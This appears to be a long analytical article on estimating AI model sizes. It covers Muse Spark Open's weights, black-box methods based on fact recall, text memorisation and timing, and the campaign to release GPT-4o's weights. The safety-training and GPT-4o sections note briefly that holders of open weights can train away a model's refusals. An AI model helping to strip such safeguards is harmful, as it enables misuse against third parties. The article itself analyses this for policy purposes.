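The attention row assumes that the gates on the model's attention output are too small to matter. Full-sized gates like K3's would add 4.2 billion parameters and bring the totals to 820 and 46 billion, which don't match Meta's figures. Narrower attention with larger gates might also fit, so the split within attention is less certain than the total. The table also leaves out whatever part of the model processes images. Given Meta's rounding, that part can have at most about 0.7 billion parameters, unless Meta didn't include it in its count.

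Meta includes both vocabulary tables when it counts active parameters. OpenAI and Moonshot leave out the input table, and by their convention Muse Spark Open would have 40 billion active parameters.

Muse Spark Open has three times as many total parameters as Grok-2 but little more than a third as many active parameters, even though both models have a hidden dimension of 8,192 and almost the same number of layers (62 and 64, respectively). The formula for a dense model would give 50 billion parameters for Muse Spark Open and 52 billion for Grok-2.

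Memory requirements give a rough check on the total. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that a local copy needs a terabyte of memory, and that Meta suggests using two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes each. At 16 bits per weight the model would take 1,632 gigabytes, so Mac users must be running a quantized copy. At 8 bits it would take 816 gigabytes, which fits on the two machines. At about 4 bits it would take about 430 gigabytes and might just fit on one, so Meta probably had 8 bits in mind when it suggested two, though long texts also need extra memory.

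### What outsiders knew about its size before October

Very little was publicly known about Muse Spark's size before the release. Quartz reported that executives at the launch described the model as optimized for speed rather than scale. In July, the wiki article *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* on systems-analysis.ru noted that Meta had not published the number of parameters, layers or training tokens. It described any claim that the model was dense or a mixture of experts as speculative.

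It is unclear whether anyone outside Meta published an estimate of Muse Spark's total parameter count. If nobody did, its release can't be used to test the accuracy of outside estimates, as Grok-2's could. The executives' remark was too vague to turn into an estimate. It seems accurate in hindsight, because Muse Spark Open has less than a third of K3's total parameters and 40% of its active parameters, but it would have seemed just as accurate for a model with 100 billion parameters.

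As with Grok-1, the weights don't reveal the training compute, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²³ operations for each trillion tokens.

### What safety training changes

Lambert quotes the model card for Muse Spark Open, which says the open version has "additional safety post-training to make it more robust against misuse". A company that runs a closed model can add filters that check requests and answers. People who download the weights can leave such filters out, so more of the protection has to be in the model itself. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave a similar reason in its announcement and said the model had met the release criteria derived from its own safety framework.

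Safety training works like other post-training. The developer gives the model prompts, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and rewards or demonstrates the answers it wants. The algorithm then adjusts the existing weights slightly to make such answers more likely, so the matrix shapes and parameter count stay the same.

Safety training is meant to make the model refuse more harmful requests, though it may also refuse some harmless ones. Most of the weights serve many purposes at once, so the training can also affect unrelated abilities such as coding or mathematics. This is why a model's test scores often change slightly after safety training.

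A company can change a model's architecture during post-training. Moonshot did so with K3.1 Pro, changing 24 attention layers to attend to only some of the earlier tokens, but Raschka still gives it the same total and active parameter counts as K3. Meta would have had no reason to change the shapes of any weights for safety training alone.

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the open-weights version of Muse Spark and mentions only safety training as a difference. That description would be seriously misleading if Muse Spark Open were a smaller model trained on Muse Spark's answers, though this is possible in principle. When Muse Glimmer came out, Raschka guessed in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, but Meta gave that model its own name.

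### Which version Meta started from

Because Muse Spark Open came out after 1.3, many observers suspected that it was a version of 1.3 that the safety training had "broken", as Lambert puts it. He thinks it much more likely that Meta started from 1.2. His first reason is that this would mean a drop of only one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and extra safety training could plausibly cause a drop that small. His second reason is that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, had said in August that Meta was preparing to release 1.2.

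The second reason, Meta's stated plan, is stronger because it is much more specific than the one-point gap. That gap fits a lightly tuned 1.2, but an unrelated model could also score one point lower, and so could a 1.3 that had lost more in training. Extra safety work would also help explain why the release took nine weeks instead of a few. Meta could have switched to 1.3 in the meantime, but then it would have had to explain why its open model was worse than the one it had promised to improve on. Lambert is probably right, though Meta has not confirmed it.

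If Lambert is right, Muse Spark 1.2 had 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. The files establish only the size of Muse Spark Open. The conclusion about Muse Spark 1.2 also relies on Meta's description of the open model as a version of Muse Spark, and on Lambert's inference about which version it is.

The sizes of the other closed versions are less certain. Meta released 1.3 only four weeks after 1.2, which is too short to pre-train a large new model from scratch, so 1.3 is most likely the same base model with more post-training, and the same size. But Meta could have been pre-training a different model in parallel for months. The original Muse Spark and 1.1 probably share the same base model too, since companies tend to use small version increments for small changes. However, if Musk's figures are correct, xAI cut its model to a sixth of its size between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3.

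The best available estimate for every closed version of Muse Spark is therefore 816 billion parameters. Meta has not confirmed this number, but it is a reasonable one to check black-box estimates against. Mixpeek's page mentions the open release but still lists the closed model's size as undisclosed. The release gives no basis for estimating the size of Muse Wonder, which may be a larger model or a similar one with better training.

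### Evidence that would settle it

Meta could provide the best evidence by letting an outside auditor compare the weights in its stored copies of 1.2 and 1.3 with the published files. Post-training usually changes each weight only slightly, so Muse Spark Open's weights would be nearly identical to its parent's. If Open resembled both 1.2 and 1.3, the auditor could see which was closer.

The auditor would still have to check that Meta's service had used the stored copy. The auditor could do this by running that copy on a set of prompts and comparing its output probabilities with records from the service.

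Outsiders who had saved output scores from 1.2 could do a weaker version of the test by checking whether the scores fit the space spanned by Muse Spark Open's output table, as Finlayson and colleagues did with checkpoints of Pythia. A list of random numbers would have about 4% of its squared length in that space (8,192 dimensions out of 202,048). An unrelated model's scores would have more, because all language models favour some tokens over others, but should still fall well short of a full match. If nearly all of the length of 1.2's scores lay in the space, the two models would almost certainly be related.

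The match would be imperfect because safety training probably changed the output table a little. The test also works only if Meta's service returned enough scores and someone kept them, and neither is certain.

Comparing answers is easier. Business Today's *Meta launches Muse Spark Open model to run on Mac Studio* lists seven companies, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, that offer the open model through their own services, so researchers don't need the hardware to run it. Researchers could ask Muse Spark Open and Meta's closed service the same obscure factual questions. Shared mistakes would be more informative than shared correct answers, because any two good models will agree on what is true. If both gave the same wrong birthplace for hundreds of minor historical figures, they would very likely have the same base model. Questions about dangerous subjects would be useless, since the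 safety training and Meta's filters both affect those answers.

This test works best for the version Meta currently serves. To test 1.2, researchers would need saved answers from it or continued access to it. Since 1.2 and 1.3 probably have the same base model, shared mistakes may not show which of the two Meta started from.

### Meta's scores and independent ones

Meta's own benchmark results need checking more than most. When Muse Spark launched, Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had been caught manipulating an earlier model's published results to make it look more capable than the version most users had. This is the same problem of identity, because Meta tested a different model from the one people could use.

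Independent testing supported at least one of Meta's scores for the original Muse Spark. VentureBeat reports that Meta claimed 80.4% on MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, and that Artificial Analysis measured 80.5%. Artificial Analysis also gave the model 52 on its overall index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Meta's self-reported score of 86.4 on CharXiv Reasoning, which tests the understanding of figures, would put Muse Spark ahead of the Gemini, GPT and Claude models.

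In July Meta said that Muse Spark 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Meta had not compared the model with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was behind them on one coding measure.

Meta and independent testers give different impressions of Muse Spark Open. Engadget reports that in Meta's benchmarks the model outperforms K3 and GLM 5.3, another leading Chinese open model, on agentic tasks and visual reasoning. Lambert places its overall performance behind both of them, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and somewhat above GLM 5.2. Both can be true, since a model that trails on a broad average may still lead on selected tasks. Lambert agrees with Meta that it is the strongest American open-weight model, "by quite some margin". Business Today gives a score of 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but doesn't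 mention who ran the test.

The April index score of 52 can't be used as a baseline for measuring the damage from safety training, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a newer version of the index on which scores are much lower. For example, Lambert gives a score of 38 for Mistral Large 4, which he calls a strong model. Comparing Muse Spark's April score with Muse Spark Open's October score would show a large drop, mostly because the index changed. A fair comparison would run Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open on the same version of the same tests, preferably with the filters around 1.2 switched off.

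### The Muse licence

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, the Muse Model License. According to Lambert, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept an acceptable use policy. The licence permits internal research and internal applications. These conditions, like Grok-2's, keep the model well outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

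Large companies also need a separate agreement with Meta, but accounts of the threshold differ. Lambert puts it at more than $20 million a month across a company's entire business, or $240 million a year. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* puts it at more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months, including affiliates.

The two accounts also differ on what triggers the requirement. Lambert says it applies to companies that deploy the model. Financial Express limits it to companies that offer access to the model or its outputs through an API or a similar paid service. On that reading, a large bank could use the model for its own customer support without a separate agreement, but a cloud company with $21 million in revenue would need one to resell access.

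Neither account is enough to establish the threshold, because both are paraphrases and only the licence file in the release is binding. Lambert links to the licence and has followed such terms for years, while Financial Express refers to gross revenue over a trailing period, which sounds closer to the wording of a contract.

Financial Express also reports that developers may use Muse Spark Open to distil smaller models. But Lambert says the conditions extend to the model's outputs and derivatives, which makes it legally unclear whether anyone can safely use its answers as synthetic training data. Permission to distil could come with those conditions, so a developer might be allowed to train a small model on the answers but have to label it "Built with Muse" and apply the same revenue limit to its users.

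Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He notes that almost nobody complied with a similar labelling rule for Llama. Researchers who only want to count the parameters face less risk under the licence, since that is internal research. But according to Mixpeek, the download on Hugging Face is gated, so they must get through Meta's access form before reading the headers of the weight files.

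## Estimating size from a model's answers, and checking the estimates

The tests proposed for Muse Spark compare a closed model with an open relative, but most closed models have none. Outsiders have to estimate the size of those models from some behaviour that varies with size. Open-weight models make this possible because their parameters can be counted. A researcher can give the same test to dozens of open models, fit a curve relating score to parameter count, and use it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the closed model resembles the open ones.

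### Price and speed

The older approach estimates size from how fast a model writes and what it costs. Like Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4, it relies on the chips having to read the active weights for every token:

Active parameters ≈ memory speed ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per weight)

If a service writes 50 tokens a second on chips that together read 10 terabytes a second, the chips can read 200 gigabytes per token. That is enough for 100 billion active parameters at 16 bits per weight, or 400 billion at 4 bits. Outsiders usually know neither the bit width nor the number of chips. A draft model like Kimi K3's also speeds up the service and makes the main model look smaller. Estimates from price also require a guess at the developer's profit margin.

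Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, notes that Epoch AI, a research group that has made such estimates, acknowledges an uncertainty of at least a factor of two. The two published speeds for Kimi K3 would give sizes that differ by a factor of 1.9, even if everything else were known. Even a perfect estimate from speed would give only the number of active parameters.

### Why rare facts take up parameters

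In April 2026 Li proposed estimating a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so if it gives the right year, it must have stored it during training. Li had spent three years asking new models about Hackergame, a Chinese university's security contest whose challenges have odd titles. In May 2024 GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but made up the titles. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023.

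Storing a fact takes a certain number of bits. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, the right one takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. For facts that contain I bits in total and a model that stores b bits per parameter, the number of parameters N must satisfy:

N ≥ I ÷ b

Earlier experiments that Li cites put b between 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that had memorised a billion founding years would therefore need at least 2.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 4.5 billion at 2 bits each.

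This bound is almost no help in estimating a real model's size, because nobody can ask a model everything it knows. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each, the answers would fit into 6,300 parameters. The questions are a sample that shows how obscure a fact can get before the model no longer recalls it. A few facts appear all over the web but most are rare, and larger models retain more of the rare ones. Li argues that the share of correct answers should therefore rise with the logarithm of the parameter count. The size estimates come from fitting that relationship to open models, and the bound only explains why it is plausible.

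The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, mostly easy ones, and 557 come from Wikidata, a public database. Another 345 require the model to name a computer scientist's field and, to show that it isn't guessing, a paper, system, institution or colleague. Li wrote or collected the remaining 97 by other means. Li later dropped 89 questions from the full set as ambiguous or wrong.

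Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs in tier 4, for example, if Alibaba's Qwen3 235B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen3 32B doesn't. Li discarded about 15% of candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This partly builds the desired result into the test, since it removes some questions that contradict the link between size and knowledge. But most of the open models that Li later tested weren't used in the sorting, and their scores follow the same line. The selection may therefore somewhat exaggerate the link, but it can't have created it.

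### From a score to a size

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

A is the average accuracy over the seven tiers, and N is the total parameter count in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and a doubling adds 4.8. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

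For a closed model, the same equation runs backwards. Grok 3 scored 76.8%, so:

log₁₀(N) = (0.768 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.31

That gives about 2.03 trillion parameters, or 2.1 trillion with Li's unrounded coefficients. Li's 90% range extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from 0.64 to 6.6 trillion. Musk's figure of 3 trillion falls within this range, but the range is wide enough to include 1 trillion and 6 trillion as well.

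To check the line, Li left out each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the estimates within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. Li's results give close estimates for the two gpt-oss models, with 106 billion parameters for the larger, which has 117 billion, and 16 billion for the smaller, which has 21 billion.

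Ordinary benchmarks are much worse for estimating size. On the 30 open models with published scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, size accounts for 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in Li's. GPQA scores also rose by about 2 points a month among models of equal size, because developers keep finding better ways to teach reasoning. If scores on obscure facts rose in the same way, a line fitted to older models would overstate the size of every new one. Li found a rise of only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the data are also consistent with a rise of 0.33 points a month, which would make a model released a year later look nearly twice its actual size.

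The R² of 0.91 is high partly because the largest model in the fit is more than ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and almost any knowledge test would separate those two. R² falls to 0.67 among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which are mostly larger. The leading closed models probably belong to this group.

Li also excluded seven of the 100 tested open models of known size from the fit, because they refused too many questions or later training had damaged their answers. That is reasonable when fitting a line, but someone testing a closed model can't know whether it should be excluded for the same reasons.

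### Lower bounds from famous texts

A second method, from May 2026, uses texts that practically every developer has in its training data instead of obscure facts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used 37 such texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. The model is given a fragment of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word, which larger models get right more often. For each text and fragment length, Nikolić tested 100 random positions with five wordings of the request, and counted a position as correct if any of the five answers was correct.

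Together with a comparison against four obscure texts, this gives 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić reduced them to a single index z, the weighted combination that best separates the models, and fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Again N is in billions. The curve's R² is 0.95, and when Nikolić held out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. To be cautious, the method halves the estimate for any new model. It also directly compares the new model with each of the 19. If the new model does significantly better than one with 111 billion parameters, for example, Nikolić concludes that it has at least 111 billion. The published bound is the higher of the two results.

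Nikolić offers only lower bounds because most possible errors make a model look too small. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so Nikolić reasons that it can't recall more than a dense model with the same total. Heavy specialisation in code can erase literary knowledge, and a company might deliberately train a model not to recite books. But a model would look too large if it was trained on the classics far more often than the reference models were, or learned from them more efficiently, and the halving is the only protection against that.

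To support the assumption of equal exposure, Nikolić shows that the same famous texts tend to be easy or hard for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with only 0.428 for the obscure texts. This is good evidence that the models' training data contain the famous texts in similar proportions. It doesn't show that each text appears equally often in every model's data, because a developer could repeat every classic three times without changing the ranking.

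Nikolić then tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models not used in the fit, and reports that every lower bound was below the model's listed size. The bounds range from 11% to 86% of the listed sizes, with a median of about 31%. The listed size in the 86% case is probably wrong. Nikolić lists Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters (8 times 22), but it is a further-trained version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters in Li's table. If WizardLM-2 is the same size, its lower bound of 151 billion is 7% too high, and the method succeeded on 15 of the 16 models.

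The results for the 21 closed models include:

| Closed model | Lower bound (billions) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 405 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | 111 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 104 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 |

The equal lower bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 don't show that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger, though Nikolić takes them as a sign that it has. Both bounds are 111 billion, the size of Cohere's Command A, one of the reference models. Every model that beats Command A but none of the larger references gets this bound unless its halved estimate is higher. Four open models in Nikolić's own test have the same bound, and their listed sizes run from 397 billion to a trillion. GPT-5.4 could therefore be several times the size of GPT-4.1.

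### Estimates from probabilities and response times

Earlier researchers measured models' hidden dimensions from output scores, but providers have since removed the features this relied on. A third paper, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), shows that stricter services still leak some architectural information. Its method, NightVision, infers a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total parameter count from the model's response times and the probabilities of the tokens it returns.

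On 32 open models, the mean error in the estimated hidden dimension was 23%, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models alone. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters and an accurate hidden dimension estimate, the mean error in both the number of layers and the parameter count was about 53%.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, an error of 53% means an estimate of 47 or 153 billion. An average doesn't show whether a few estimates were terrible and the rest decent. Also, an underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, even if it is a thousand times too small, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. The 53% average is therefore not directly comparable with Li's median factor of 1.48.

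NightVision doesn't depend on a model's factual knowledge or on which questions it answers, so it usefully complements the other two methods. But its size estimates use response times, which also depend on hardware and service load, so they presumably share some of the older approach's problems. It is also expensive. Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

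### Refusals and later training

Li's scoring treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses more often gets a lower size estimate than one with the same knowledge that refuses less. On tier 5 questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the time and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of the time. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which the formula converts to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic may have made the newer model smaller, but it is very unlikely to be 22 times smaller.

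Nikolić's lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is 405 billion parameters, far above the 157 billion at the top of the range from Li's formula. At least one of them must be wrong, probably Li's, because a model has much more reason to refuse a question about an obscure researcher than a request for the next word of *Moby Dick*. Li warns that the estimates for heavily safety-trained models are lower bounds. That warning also applies to the estimate of 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, which refuses far more often than Opus 4.6 did.

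The open models show how large the effect can be, because their true sizes are known. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Li's formula gives 181 billion when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first, a twelvefold difference from the same weights. Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research made by further training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, comes out at 58 billion in Li's results. On the hard tiers, it mostly refused to answer and gave hardly any wrong answers. Yet Nikolić used Hermes as one of the two largest references, and its recall of famous texts fits its size to within a factor of two. A model from Nex-AGI, built on DeepSeek V3.1, has 671 billion parameters but was estimated at 8 billion.

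Penalizing wrong answers would reward caution, but the estimates would then depend on the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer loses a full point, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion. Li used such a penalty in an earlier version and raised negative tier scores to zero, but the text left that step out of its description of the scores. Two readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, noticed the mismatch. For GPT-5.5, the step made the difference between estimates of 4.9 trillion and 1.5 trillion parameters. Li dropped the penalty in the July revision, which removes the need to choose its size but leaves the problem of refusals.

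Li's formula also overestimates some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the formula gives 1.5 trillion. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 357 billion, but the formula gives 1 trillion. Perhaps their developers trained them on more text, or on text with more of the facts that Li asks about. The test can't distinguish a larger model from one with better training data. When V4 Flash and V4 Pro both answer directly, the formula puts Flash at eight times the size of Pro, although Flash is less than a fifth as large.

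### Experts and the limits of the fitted range

Li's scores correlate better with total parameters than with active ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, R² is 0.67 for the total count and 0.41 for the active count, which suggests that a model stores facts across all its experts. If both methods worked well, Li's test would give a closed model's total parameter count, and estimates from speed would give its active count.

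Recall of famous texts may depend more on the active parameters. Nikolić's unhalved estimates for the open mixture-of-experts models are mostly between a fifth and two thirds of the true total, while the estimates for held-out dense models showed no such shortfall. This could explain part of the gap between the two methods on some closed models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Li's formula gives 245 billion parameters and Nikolić's unhalved estimate is 17 billion. The first is closer to the old guess of 175 billion and the second to the 20 billion from the Forbes article, so each method can be used to support a different rumour.

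Both methods also lack good references at the size of the largest closed models. Li has very few open models at or above a trillion parameters, and none above 1.6 trillion. The estimates for GPT-5.5 (4.7 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 (3.5 trillion) therefore depend on the line continuing straight beyond the last known point. Li reports a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5 and adds that the real uncertainty above a trillion is wider. In Nikolić's method, no direct comparison can give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense reference. Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion parameters, would extend Li's range considerably, but the July revision does not include it.

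### Estimates against counted weights

A good test of these methods uses a model whose size did not influence the fit. An even better test is an estimate published while the model was closed, which can be checked once the weights are released. The table combines the papers' results, in billions of parameters, for models with known or claimed sizes. The Li figures for DeepSeek V3.1 and MiMo-V2-Pro come from putting their published scores into the formula.

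| Model | Total size | Li's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound | Role in the fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 152 | 405 | In neither |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000, according to Nikolić | 296 | 111 | In neither |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 | not tested | 151 | In neither |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 405 | In Li's |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 1,300 | 222 | In Li's |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 333 | 111 | In Li's |
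| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 356 | 111 | In Li's |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 83 | 104 | In Li's |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 106 | not tested | In Li's |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 16 | not tested | In Li's |
| Grok 3 | 3,000, according to Musk | 2,100 | not tested | In neither |
| Grok 4 | 3,000, according to Musk | 2,000 | not tested | In neither |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 | not tested | not tested | In neither |
| Grok-1 | 316 | not tested | not tested | In neither |
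| Grok-2 | 270 | not tested | not tested | In neither |

For models in Li's fit, the rows mainly show how closely the line matches the data used to draw it. DeepSeek V3.1 is a fairer test. Its weights were already public, but Li's table gives no size for it, so it apparently wasn't in the fit. The formula's estimate is too low by a factor of 4.4, and the true size lies outside the 90% range. If Nikolić's figure of a trillion parameters is right, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also falls just outside its range. Two models are too few to judge the method, and both refused a large share of the harder questions. But refusals are also common among closed models, so the same error may affect many of Li's estimates for them.

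Alibaba's closed Qwen3.5 Flash may well be the same model as its open Qwen3.5-35B, which would provide another check on the estimates. Both scored 54.8% in Li's results, and their scores on the separate tiers never differ by more than five points. If so, Li's estimate of 84 billion parameters for the open model is also 2.4 times the closed model's actual size, while Nikolić's lower bound of 27 billion for Flash is correct.

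Li's paper also compares models' wrong answers. When two models from different companies both get an obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share weights. Looking for shared mistakes could therefore help settle whether Muse Spark Open and Meta's closed versions are the same.

The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the clearest predictions in the table, since Li published them without access to the weights. So far they can only be compared with Musk's statements. Li also estimated the sizes of several closed models from companies that often publish weights, such as GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3 Max. If those weights are released, the estimates can be checked. Until then, the methods remain largely untested on closed models.

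Researchers can test Li's formula on new models without waiting for more releases. It predicts scores of about 63% for Grok-2, 70% for Muse Spark Open and 79% for Kimi K3, each plus or minus 8 points. Li writes in one place that the questions are public and in another that they should stay private, but also describes how to generate an equivalent set. If Kimi K3 scored 65%, the formula would estimate its size at 370 billion parameters, which would be a good reason to distrust the formula's estimates for other models of its actual size.

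## The campaign to release GPT-4o

Researchers could also check their size estimates if OpenAI published one of its retired models. Some users of GPT-4o have been asking for that, though not to learn its size. OpenAI launched the model, which works with text, images and sound, in May 2024, and many people came to prefer its conversational style to that of its successors. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the fullest account of their campaign.

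### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Users complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Reddit question session, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), Altman also promised ample notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

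Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, OpenAI's paid interface for software. The API offered several versions of the model, including snapshots, which are dated copies that don't change. In the table below, the ChatGPT date comes from OpenAI's January announcement, and the API dates come from its *Deprecations* page and a later edition of that page.

| Version | End of access | Notice |
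|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The October shutdown almost certainly went ahead, since by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024 snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for the last two snapshots, and a developer complained about this on OpenAI's forum on 30 October.

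The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion*, which relays a Wired report, says the model's fans consider the version left in the API a poor substitute for the more talkative chatgpt-4o-latest. Anyone who asks for GPT-4o's weights therefore has to specify which version.

### Three demands and their support

The most popular demand is that OpenAI keep serving the model. A petition for this opened in April 2025, before the first removal, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Three smaller petitions call for OpenAI to release the weights.

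| Petition | Main demand | Signatures | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT* | Keep serving GPT-4o | 23,930 | 11 October 2026 |
| *Open Source GPT-4o* | Publish its weights under an open licence | 1,966 | 12 May 2026 |
| *Save GPT-4o* | Publish its weights for non-commercial research | 472 | 11 October 2026 |
| *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* | Publish the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 255 | 16 May 2026 |

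*Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition for the model's weights that opened in February, has one signature for every fifty on the petition to keep the model. Of the other two petitions for the weights, *Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025) has about four times as many signatures as *Save GPT-4o*, and *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* (Foster) has 255. If nobody signed more than one of these three, about nine people signed the petition to keep the model for every one who signed for the weights.

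Part of the gap probably reflects what each demand would give ordinary users. They could carry on as before if OpenAI kept serving GPT-4o, but if it only published the weights, they would need a machine to run them on. If the model has 200 billion parameters, which is unconfirmed, even a 4-bit copy would take 100 gigabytes of memory, more than nearly all home computers have. Most users would have to rely on a company to host the model. A non-commercial licence, as in *Save GPT-4o*, would probably rule out paid hosting, though the Apache 2.0 licence that Foster suggests would allow it.

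OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. *Save GPT-4o* disputes this measure because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI's percentage covers all users and one in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of everyone would be 2% of those who had the choice. And 0.1% of 100 million people is 100,000, four times the number who signed the largest petition.

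The third and most modest demand is that OpenAI not delete the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a forum post, a developer accepts that the model will be retired and asks only whether OpenAI will keep the weights, even in storage that the public can't reach. *Save GPT-4o* also contains the words "Do not delete the 4-series", but the text that follows is about affordable access, which is the first demand. None of the four petitions is about preservation alone, so support for it is hard to measure.

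Campaigners often combine these demands. The #keep4o community's press release of 10 February, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿* (2026), called for renewed access in ChatGPT, the release of text-only weights, and an apology from OpenAI's leaders.

### The July statement and the system card

At the end of July 2026, opensource4o, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, made the most specific request so far. It asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence and, until it decides whether to do so, to promise publicly not to delete the model.

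The coalition's safety argument relies on the system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks that OpenAI published in August 2024. According to QbitAI, the coalition argues in its statement that the weights should be public because OpenAI rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But OpenAI rated the model medium-risk in a fourth category, persuasion, which made the overall rating medium too. Persuasion is also the category closest to the complaints about GPT-4o, which concern its effect on the people who talk to it.

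The card is also seven months older than the version the coalition wants. Later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the 2024 ratings may not apply to that version. OpenAI made those ratings for a model that it would run itself. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, so a decision to publish needs tests of what the model can do after such training.

The low ratings are still relevant because seven months of updates are unlikely to have turned GPT-4o into a serious biological or cyber threat. People who want help with an attack can also already download far stronger models, such as Kimi K3. The card supports the coalition's case on those two risks but not on emotional harm.

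### The October proposal

On 7 October a long-time campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release. OpenAI would adopt a general policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without releasing the training data, the training process, its internal tools or its post-training methods. OpenAI would not have to keep serving the model.

The comparison is mostly accurate, but competitors would still learn part of the recipe from the architecture and from any traces of the training data, like those Finke found in gpt-oss.

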